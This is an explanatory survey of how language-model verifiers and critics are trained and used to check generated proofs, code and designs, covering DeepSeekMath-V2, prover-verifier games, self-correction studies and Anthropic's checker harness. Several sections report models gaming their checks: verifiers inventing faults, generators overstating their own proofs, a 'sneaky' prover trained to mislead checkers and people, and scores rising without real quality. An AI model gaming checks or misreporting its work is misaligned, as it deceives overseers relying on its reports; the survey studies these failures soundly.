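A validator can't check a new mathematical proof by looking it up, as it could a birthplace. Formal proof checkers can verify only proofs written in their own specialised languages. Comparing the final answer with a known one doesn't help much either, since many problems ask for a proof rather than a numerical answer.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used experts' grades instead. They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. They then trained a verifier to read a proof, list its issues and predict the grade, with the reward

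R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s is the experts' grade, s′ is the verifier's, and R_format is 1 if the response contains the required parts and 0 otherwise. If the experts gave a proof 0 and the verifier gives it 0.5, the reward is 0.5.

This formula does not include the list of issues. Suppose that step 4 of a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, so the experts give the proof 0. A verifier that flags step 2, which is correct, and also gives the proof 0 earns the full reward. Training therefore does not discourage invented faults, and a generator that followed this verifier's advice would rewrite step 2 and leave the error in step 4.

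A judge can also reach the right verdict for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of proofs with a reward of this kind, based only on whether its verdict matched a human label. With one prompt, training raised its F1 score on a separate set of proofs from 37 to 69, but the untrained judge had already reached 69 with a stricter prompt. (F1 combines the share of accepted proofs that are valid with the share of valid proofs that are accepted.) On problems with known answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer went from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that the judge mainly learned to be stricter and to spot stylistic signs of a weak proof, such as missing justifications.

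They also found that a crude rule agreed with 65% of the human labels in one widely used dataset, more than GPT-4.1 did. The rule rejects every proof for a problem that mentions a triangle, and accepts any other proof that contains a row of three hyphens. Language models often failed at geometry, and the models that wrote the most correct proofs happened to separate their sections with hyphens. A verifier trained on such labels could learn the same shortcuts.

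### Checking the verifier's reasons

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second checker, the *meta-verifier*, which evaluates the verifier's analysis of a proof. Experts graded a set of these analyses according to whether the issues were real and whether they justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict those grades, and its own grade, R_meta, then became part of the verifier's reward:

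R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score no longer makes up for an invented fault. The verifier that blamed step 2 would now get 0 × 1 = 0, if the meta-verifier recognised the mistake. This should be easier than finding faults from scratch, because the meta-verifier has a specific claim to check.

The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's accuracy in predicting grades stayed the same. This is what one would expect if the verifier had given better reasons for the same verdicts. However, the verifier had just been trained to raise the meta-verifier's scores, so the true improvement could be smaller.

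Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent test in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained one verifier with a reward for its verdict alone and another with a reward that also depended on its reasons, then compared both with experts' verdicts on 94 held-out proofs. The first rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs and the second 72.1%, while both accepted nearly the same number of valid proofs. The gap is a handful of proofs at most, but it suggests that better reasons can lead to better verdicts too.

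Their larger test, on 888 proofs, shows how often untrained judges are right for the wrong reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% of all the invalid proofs for reasons that matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for instance by treating a conventional omission as a serious gap.

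### Rewarding the generator for admitting errors

DeepSeek's generator trains on the verifier's score for its proofs. Shao and colleagues noticed, though, that when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. After each proof, the generator writes an analysis in the verifier's format and gives itself a score. The total is

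R = R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self)

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_self is highest when the generator gives its own proof the same score as the verifier does and the generator's analysis is sound. It equals (1 − |difference between the two scores|) × a meta-verification grade for the analysis. The table gives the reward in several cases, assuming the format is right and, unless noted, the analysis is sound.

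| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that admits a fatal error in its proof earns a reward of 0.24, while one that hides the error earns nothing. But a correct proof always earns more than an honest report of a failed one, so the generator does best by finding its errors and fixing them before it answers. This scheme assumes the verifier's score is correct. If the verifier misses an error, a generator that also misses it gets the full reward, and one that reports it loses part of the 0.24.

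Unlike in RLAC, the verifier gets no reward when the generator fails, so the two models are not opponents. They also share much of their training, because the generator starts from the verifier's weights and each later verifier starts from a model that combines both skills.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new graded proofs to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the grading. The verifier analyses each new proof many times. When an analysis reports an issue, the meta-verifier assesses it several times, and the issue is confirmed if most assessments agree. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed issue, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are thrown out.

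This procedure replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure. The procedure guards much better against invented faults than missed ones, because it requires confirmation only when a fault is reported. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, proofs with that error enter the training data graded as perfect, and the next verifier learns to accept them.

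### Searching until no check objects

The finished generator can also refine its work without further training. It writes a proof and assesses it, then uses both to try again, until it gives itself a perfect score or reaches a limit of eight attempts. On 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), more attempts led to higher-scoring proofs. When Shao and colleagues ran 32 separate attempts at each problem and let the generator pick its best, the chosen proofs scored well above the average. The verifier supplied all these scores, so they show that the generator had learned to predict and satisfy the verifier, and are only indirect evidence of better mathematics.

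For the hardest problems, they used a much larger search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and analyses each of them 64 times.
2. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, favouring those that report a problem.
3. It writes a revised proof for each pair, which makes 512 new proofs, and adds them to the pool.
4. The cycle repeats up to 16 times, and ends early if a proof passes all 64 of its checks.

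The same model writes and checks the proofs, so its 64 passes are far from independent. Mathematicians therefore graded the highest-scoring proofs from the main competitions.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, gold-medal level | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved and partial credit on one, gold-medal level | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; best human score 90 | Experts |
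| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's IMO gold-medal system on the basic half, close to it on the advanced half | Experts |
| 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category | Its own verifier |
| IMO shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Scores rise with more attempts | Its own verifier |

The expert-graded results are strong evidence that a verifier made of language models can guide a generator to correct proofs of hard problems. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is much weaker, because DeepSeek had trained its generator to score well with the verifier that did the grading, and the other two models had no such training. Shao and colleagues also report that every problem the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and that on the others the generator usually identified the real flaws in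 its own work. They don't report how often a wrong proof passed all 64, which someone using the search without an expert would need to know.

### Planting errors on purpose

The verifiers described so far learn from mistakes a generator makes while trying to answer correctly. Another approach trains a model to make mistakes deliberately, so that the checker can learn from errors designed to get past it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) did this with school-level maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, mainly to make solutions easier for people to check.

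The generator, or *prover*, plays one of two roles. It earns a reward for convincing a verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role, and with wrong ones in the deceptive role, which Kirchner and colleagues call "sneaky". The verifier is a much smaller model, trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. It trains again at the start of each round on a mixture that includes the latest deceptive solutions, so tricks that worked in one round tend to fail in the next. A program marks a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one.

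OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes examples of deceptive solutions to a word problem. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. An early deceptive solution correctly finds that Shawna is 9, but then says that 5 × 9 is 36. Two rounds later, the deceptive solution makes Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is now right, but the solution makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three.

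Kirchner and colleagues then gave people up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became so hard to follow that people made nearly twice as many mistakes. With the verifier in the loop, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds, until they were about as accurate as they had been with the original model. People became less accurate at checking the deceptive prover's solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. If it holds, the training also produces a model that is good at misleading people, even though that model was trained only against a small verifier.

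The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it achieved only about half the gain in correct answers that training for correctness alone produced. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid it by first training a model to solve problems, then training a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check.

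Known answers were essential to the game. As a test, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers to maximise the verifier's score, with no reward for correctness. A prover trained against a verifier from an early round could learn to score well while solving fewer than one in five problems. Provers took longer to learn to fool verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool.

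*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies the game to single steps instead of whole solutions. The generator alters a correct step from a reference solution, and the checker, a process reward model, decides whether the altered step is correct. The checker gets +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. The generator gets +1 for an error that the checker accepts, 0 for one that it catches, and −1 if the altered step is still correct. The penalty discourages the generator from leaving steps correct, which is the easiest way to get them accepted.

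An ordinary program, rather than a language model, compares each altered step with the original to decide whether it contains an error. It checks, among other things, whether the formulas are equivalent, the numbers agree and the units are consistent. This makes it hard for either player to earn a reward through persuasion. But a program that works by comparison may misjudge a valid step that takes a different route from the original.

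In one example, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The question is how likely a 2 is on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it misread the rule and doubled every number on the die. Later still, it worked out both cases correctly, 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took their unweighted average, 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

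Juneja and colleagues tested the checker by using it to guide four other models through five sets of maths problems. They report an average improvement of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier process reward model, though a plain average of the individual scores they list gives about 2.3. They also used the checker's scores as a training reward. A 12-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 86.8% of one set of problems, compared with 80.0% after training on final answers alone.

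The checker often missed errors where a theorem was used though its conditions didn't hold. In one case, it accepted the use of a test for alternating series on a series whose terms don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the checker had little practice with such errors because the generator, its opponent in the adversarial game, rarely managed to plant them.

*SPC* (2025) uses a related game in which a planted error counts as real only if it ruins the rest of the solution. Models that continue from the original step must succeed at least 75% of the time, and models that continue from the altered step must never succeed. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) trains the generator to cope with invented faults. A misleading critic makes up an error when the generator's solution is correct, and a helpful critic points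 out the real error when the solution is wrong. The generator isn't told which critic it is facing and has to decide whether to change its answer. Revision loops need this skill because a generator that accepts every objection will sometimes replace a correct solution with a wrong one.

### An anchor outside the game

In all these designs, something other than the two players determines which faults are real, at least at the start.

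| Design | What settles whether a fault is real | When training uses it |
|---|---|---|
| RLAC, biographies | Wikipedia, through FactScore | For every accusation |
| RLAC, code | A tested reference solution | For every test input |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Experts' grades for proofs and for analyses | Early rounds; later only through models trained on those grades |
| Prover-verifier game | Known final answers | For every solution |
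| Adversarial process reward model | A program that compares steps with a reference solution | For every altered step |

The players can't change these anchors by becoming more persuasive, so an invented fault gets the checker no reward when the anchor is accurate. DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest to doing without an anchor. Its last rounds relied on the models' own judgement, but those models had learned from experts, and experts graded the main results. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its anchor from a formal proof checker, which labels each step of 10,634 ordinary-language proofs once, before training. The verifiers trained on those labels work without the proof checker.

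Results depend heavily on the quality of the ground truth used to check the verifier, and on how often training returns to it. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a search algorithm altered programs step by step to raise a verifier's score. With a verifier that was always right, the search produced good programs, with a true score of 0.869. With a frozen learned verifier, the true score stalled at 0.178. When the researchers ran some of the programs every 25 steps and updated the learned verifier with the results, the true score reached 0.297, which still left most of the gap to the perfect verifier.

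Many tasks have no Wikipedia page or answer key to check a response against. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tried RLAC on questions such as whether a speaker is joking or what someone prefers, with a frozen copy of the original model as the validator. Scores rose by 10.6 points on questions about preferences and by about 2 on sentiment and intent, but fell by 1.2 on humour.

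Their own method used the same frozen model as its validator and did much better, with gains of 30.7 points on preferences and 3.2 to 6.4 on the others. It takes two competing answers and asks the validator narrow questions about evidence that would favour one of them, such as whether a speaker's tone contradicts the words. Part of the anchor is therefore the recording or conversation, which training can't alter. Ong and colleagues still used human labels to choose which version of each model to keep, but these results suggest that a model can be a useful validator when it is given a specific question and the relevant evidence.

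## Revising with a prompted checker, without training

Training a checker requires labelled examples, and training a generator against it requires a lot of compute. A developer who has neither can still add a checker's criticisms to the generator's prompt and ask it to try again. Neither model's weights change, so the result depends on whether the criticisms are correct and whether the generator can fix the faults without making the rest of its output worse.

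### Self-Refine and Reflexion

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version of this loop. One model writes the first draft, the feedback and the revision, using a separate prompt for each. Each revision prompt contains all the earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends when the feedback contains a stop signal, or after four rounds, and returns the last draft. In one example, a program adds up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. In its feedback, the model calls this slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, which it then uses in the revised program.

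Across seven tasks, revision raised the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45% on a task that required a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, but only from 92.9% to 93.1% in school-level maths. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain in maths to poor feedback, because ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain in maths rose to more than 5 points.

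The type of feedback also affected the results. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of a set of programs on its first attempt. Revising without feedback raised this to 24.8%, general advice to make the code more efficient raised it to 26.0%, and specific advice raised it to 27.5%. Specific feedback made a much bigger difference when the task was to reverse the sentiment of a review, with a score of 43.2 compared with 31.2 for general feedback.

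*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar loop for tasks that a model can restart. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and the next attempt begins with its last few notes in the prompt. In a text game about household chores, the checker was a simple rule that triggered a note and a restart if the model had repeated an action more than three times with the same result, or had taken more than 30 actions. The model completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 rounds. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Reflexion solved 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone.

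Reflexion also did well on questions about Wikipedia articles, but there the checker compared each answer with the correct one, and the model retried only the questions it had got wrong. The loop could therefore never replace a right answer with a wrong one, as it could if the correct answers weren't already known.

### The self-correction debate

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much this protection helped. Models reviewed and revised their answers for up to two rounds, first using the correct answers to decide when to stop, then without them. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

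| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping once correct | Revised twice without outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Revision lowered every score when the model wasn't given the correct answers. In maths, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Many of the wrong options on the multiple-choice test look plausible, and a request to find problems may have pushed the model towards one of them.

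Huang and colleagues found two other reasons to doubt the early successes. First, some comparisons were between methods that used different numbers of responses. When copies of a model debated each GSM8K problem, producing nine responses in all, they got 83.0% of the problems right, while a majority vote over nine separate answers got 88.2%. Second, some initial prompts were weak. With Self-Refine's own prompts, revision improved the score on the sentence-writing task from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions from the feedback prompt into the initial prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

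The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) similarly concluded that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available.

### What newer models have changed

Newer models do better, mostly on problems where a mistake is easy to spot. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five of them answer problems, then review and revise their answers without outside feedback. The largest gains came on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the clauses. The table shows some results as percentages of all answers. "Fixed" means revision turned a wrong answer into a right one, and "broken" means the reverse.

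| Model and test | Right before | Right after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, hard reasoning, open answers | 35.3 | 47.0 | 14.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level questions | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

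Revision pays only if it fixes more answers than it breaks. Suppose that a generator is right with probability p, and that revision fixes a share f of its wrong answers and breaks a share b of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)f − pb.

A more accurate generator needs a much more careful reviser, because it leaves fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. If the generator is right half the time, revision raises accuracy as long as the share of wrong answers the reviser fixes (f) exceeds the share of right answers it spoils (b). If the generator is right 95% of the time, f has to be more than 19 times b. A reviser that spoils one right answer in 100 must then fix about one wrong answer in five to break even.

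Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with answering again, so some of their gains could come from the second attempt rather than the review. Tao, Friedland and colleagues made that comparison with five older models in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026). On a multiple-choice maths test, revising was statistically no better than answering afresh for four of the models and slightly worse for the fifth. When the models had to guess the score that went with a film review, revising made all five less accurate. Further tests with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern.

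Whether a second pass helps seems to depend on whether it does work that the first one didn't. Going through the clauses of a SAT problem adds no outside information, yet it can reveal a mistake that the first attempt overlooked. Tao and colleagues argue that a model learns nothing new about a question by rereading its own answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because their human annotators got no new information either, and they still improved from 83% to 88% on average on the maths test.

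In most open-ended work, finding a fault is harder than fixing it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields from law to mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten items. Over five turns of unaided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the prompt listed the checklist items that the last answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. That gain overstates what ordinary criticism could achieve, because most of the checklists came from reference answers and may have given away part of the solution. Even so, the models were evidently much better at fixing faults that someone else had named than at finding their own.

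### Anthropic's harness

The most detailed practical example of such a loop is the GAN-inspired one at Anthropic, which its engineer described in March 2026. It was a *harness*, meaning the software that gives models their prompts and tools and passes work between them. The first version designed web pages, and its checker graded them on four criteria:

- Design quality asked whether the colours, type, layout and images worked together as a whole.
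- Originality asked for signs of deliberate choices, and penalised templates and familiar marks of AI design such as purple gradients over white cards.
- Craft covered technical basics such as spacing and contrast.
- Functionality asked whether a visitor could understand the page and use it without guessing.

The first two criteria carried more weight because Claude already did well on the others. The checker used Playwright, a tool that lets a program operate a web browser, to move around the live page and take screenshots. It then scored each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator read the critique and either refined its design or started again in a new style. A full run could take four hours. For a fictional Dutch art museum, the generator had produced a polished but unsurprising dark page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a 3D room with paintings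 on the walls and doorways to other galleries.

The generator's prompt also contained the four criteria, and even its first attempts were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. Part of the improvement therefore came from better instructions rather than the checker, as in Huang and colleagues' sentence-writing test.

The second version built whole applications and added a *planner*, which expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product description. The planner left out most technical details, since a mistake there would have spread to everything built on it. The generator then built one feature at a time, after negotiating a contract with the checker. The generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the checker reviewed the proposal. The contract for one part of a game-making program had 27 criteria. The checker then used the application as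 a customer would and graded its depth, functionality, appearance and code. If any grade fell below its minimum, the feature went back to the generator with a list of faults.

The engineer compared this harness with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a program with a playable game, although a wall in one level was too high to get past. The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

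The account is useful as one engineer's observations, but it isn't a controlled study. It compares one run of the harness with one run of a single agent on the same request, and the engineer who built the harness judged the results. The comparison also can't separate the checker's contribution from that of the planner, which had turned the one-sentence request into 16 features. For the price of the harness run, the engineer could have run the single agent 20 times and kept the best program.

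A simpler version with Claude Opus 4.6 built a music production program for the browser in about four hours, for $124. The checker now examined the whole program instead of each feature. In its first report, it flagged that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in its second, that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The engineer made a short song with the finished program, but because Claude can't hear, the checker was little help with how the music sounded.

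The engineer reports that the untuned checker approved work with known faults and tested only the obvious features. After several rounds of tuning, it still missed small layout problems and bugs in less accessible parts of a program. In the web-page runs, the pages tended to grow more complicated with each round, and the last version was not always the best.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the commercial version of the loop raised success rates by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. These figures come from Anthropic's own tests, and the announcement does not give the number of tasks or the extra cost.

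### Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline

Mathematical proofs are a cleaner test, because experts largely agree on whether a proof is right. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model as both generator and checker, with no web search, code or other tools. The pipeline has five steps:

1. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it.
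2. Under a different prompt, the model acts as verifier. It goes through the solution step by step and writes a bug report, which separates critical errors from gaps in the justification. The prompt forbids it to repair anything.
3. The model may then review the bug report and delete objections that are mistaken.
4. The generator corrects the solution. If it disagrees with an objection, the prompt encourages it to rewrite the passage more clearly.
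5. The solution goes back to the verifier. The pipeline accepts it only if it passes five separate checks, and gives up on it if serious faults keep appearing.

The five checks guard against a verifier that sometimes overlooks an error. If it misses a certain error 30% of the time and the checks are independent, it will miss that error in all five about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). But if the model can't identify why the step is wrong, it will probably miss the error every time. The rule also rejects some correct proofs, since one that passes each check 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time.

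With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 later solved with a trained verifier. MathArena, which independently tests models on mathematics contests, had given the same three models 32 attempts at each problem and let them select their best. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. The comparison is not quite even, because Huang and Yang could repeat their pipeline as often as they needed and their evidence is the proofs they published, whereas human graders marked the solutions in MathArena's test.

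MathArena later ran the pipeline on a contest for university students. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human contestants. The same model alone scored 57.7%. This is good evidence that the pipeline as a whole works, but checking may not account for all of the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request, and on olympiad problems it almost always used them all, so each further request also let it reason for longer.

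All three models failed on the sixth olympiad problem. Gemini's attempt relied on a false assumption about how tiles could be placed on a grid, and repeated checking did not lead it to a correct proof. Huang and Yang's impression from long use is that their verifier seldom missed critical errors and sometimes flagged gaps that a mathematician would ignore, but they did not measure its false-acceptance rate.

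### Why a separate checker can help

A model can sometimes find an error it has just made, partly because its response to an error depends on where the error appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message. One model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when the user made it, but stopped without correcting it when the claim appeared in its own answer. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models could often recognise the mistake but did not check for it unprompted.

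Planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones, though. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A fresh context only helps a model use knowledge it already has.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a similar effect in code review. Models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. Tests showed which fixes worked. When a model rated its fix in a new context, there was a 99% chance that a working fix would score higher than a faulty one. This fell to 92% when the rating came later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it came in the same response as the fix, mainly because the models overrated their faulty fixes. Telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the bias, so hiding the author's name matters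 less than starting a new conversation.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a smaller study, found a weaker benefit from reviewing in a fresh session. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Reviews were scored on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that were right. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to count as a real difference, and a second review there scored 21.7%. The fresh reviewer found only about 27% of the planted errors.

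A checker also has a narrower job than the generator, because it can check one step or one criterion at a time, while the generator has to deal with the whole problem as it writes. Anthropic advises customers to make each criterion specific, such as requiring that a file have a column of numeric prices, because asking vaguely for good data leads to inconsistent grades.

Tools can give the checker information that the generator never had. The single agent's game looked complete until the engineer tried to play it and found that it was broken. A checker that operates the program can find this out the same way, while one that only reads the code has to work out what would happen. This feedback comes from outside the model, so it also answers Tao and colleagues' objection.

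### When a checker adds only cost

A checker adds little when the generator already does the task reliably. The applications that the engineer at Anthropic built with Opus 4.5 were close to the limit of what the model could do alone, and the checker caught serious faults throughout. Opus 4.6 did many of the same tasks well by itself, and for those the engineer calls the checker "unnecessary overhead". The checker still helped with the parts of a build that remained difficult.

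At the other extreme, a checker can't help a generator that lacks the ability to do better. In Stav and colleagues' tests, Mistral Large scored close to zero on the word-guessing game Wordle, and revision didn't help. Revision also did little or no good on tasks such as recommending films, where an answer is hard to check and reasoning again adds little. On such tasks, a model may even make needless changes. In Codenames, a game of one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

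Extra attempts can raise scores without any criticism, so a fair test gives the generator the checker's full instructions from the start and compares the loop with using the same amount of compute to draw more samples. Revision and resampling can also be combined. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) has a model write several solutions, criticise and correct each one, and then take a majority vote, which requires answers that a program can count. For a long piece of work such as an application, it is more practical to use the engineer's method of removing one part of the harness at a time and restoring it only if the result gets worse.

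## Why the checker's score can rise while quality does not

Most of the loops described so far rely on the checker's verdict to decide which outputs to keep, revise or reinforce. A short argument explains how such a loop can raise the checker's score without improving the work:

1. The checker makes errors.
2. Some of those errors favour outputs that the generator can produce.
3. The loop favours whatever the checker scores highly.
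4. Nothing else in the loop measures true quality.

The loop therefore favours outputs with undeservedly high scores as much as good ones. If undeserved scores are easier to get, the loop will mostly find those, and the score will rise while quality stalls or falls. This is Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less trustworthy once people make it their goal. The argument shows only that this can happen, and the risk in a particular loop depends on how far each premise holds.

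### Testing the premises

If the checker never made errors, the generator could score well only by doing good work. A program that compares an answer with a known one is close to error-free, at least for the answer itself. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method of choosing among the generator's outputs can fully make up for an imperfect checker's errors. For any method, there are cases in which its result falls short of the ideal by at least ¼√(C·ε²), where ε² is the mean squared error of the checker's scores on the generator's ordinary outputs and C measures how rarely the generator gives ideal answers. If the ideal is a single answer that the generator gives one time in 16, C is 16. With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall in those cases is then at least 0.1.

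A checker's errors let bad work through only if they favour outputs that the generator produces. A checker might give full marks to any essay in Latin, but this won't matter if the generator never writes in Latin. Training can weaken this protection, because the generator can start to produce new kinds of output that the checker overrates.

A loop can also use a checker without rewarding high scores from it. The self-trained verification method, for example, based its reward on known solutions.

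The last premise fails if someone occasionally measures true quality and acts on the result. Hegazy and colleagues use records of past runs, labelled with the correct verdicts, to decide which acceptances to trust in a new run. Measuring true quality costs money, and the results must not influence the generator. Otherwise the measurement becomes another checker, with errors the generator can exploit.

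### The arithmetic of acceptance

Suppose 20% of a generator's outputs are right, and the checker accepts 95% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, it accepts 19 of the 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 19 of the 27 accepted outputs, or about 70%, are right. The other rows of the table each change one number.

| Outputs that are right | False-acceptance rate | Accepted per 100 outputs | Share of accepted outputs that are right |
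|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 27 | 70% |
| 5% | 10% | 14 | 33% |
| 20% | 50% | 59 | 32% |
| 20% | 1% | 20 | 96% |

The odds that an accepted output is right equal the odds before checking multiplied by the checker's acceptance rate for right outputs divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. In the first row, this ratio is 95/10 = 9.5, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9.5 to 4, which is a probability of 70%. Cutting the false-acceptance rate from 10% to 1% raises that probability to 96%, whereas leaving it at 10% and accepting every right output instead of 95% of them raises the probability only to 71%.

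Extra tries make acceptance more likely but leave these shares unchanged. If tries are independent, the checker accepts an output on the first try 27% of the time and within ten tries 96% of the time. The first accepted output is right 70% of the time, whichever try it comes from. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, conclude that an imperfect checker limits accuracy no matter how many samples are drawn. They also found that weaker models produced more false positives on two sets of programming problems with limited tests, as the second row suggests.

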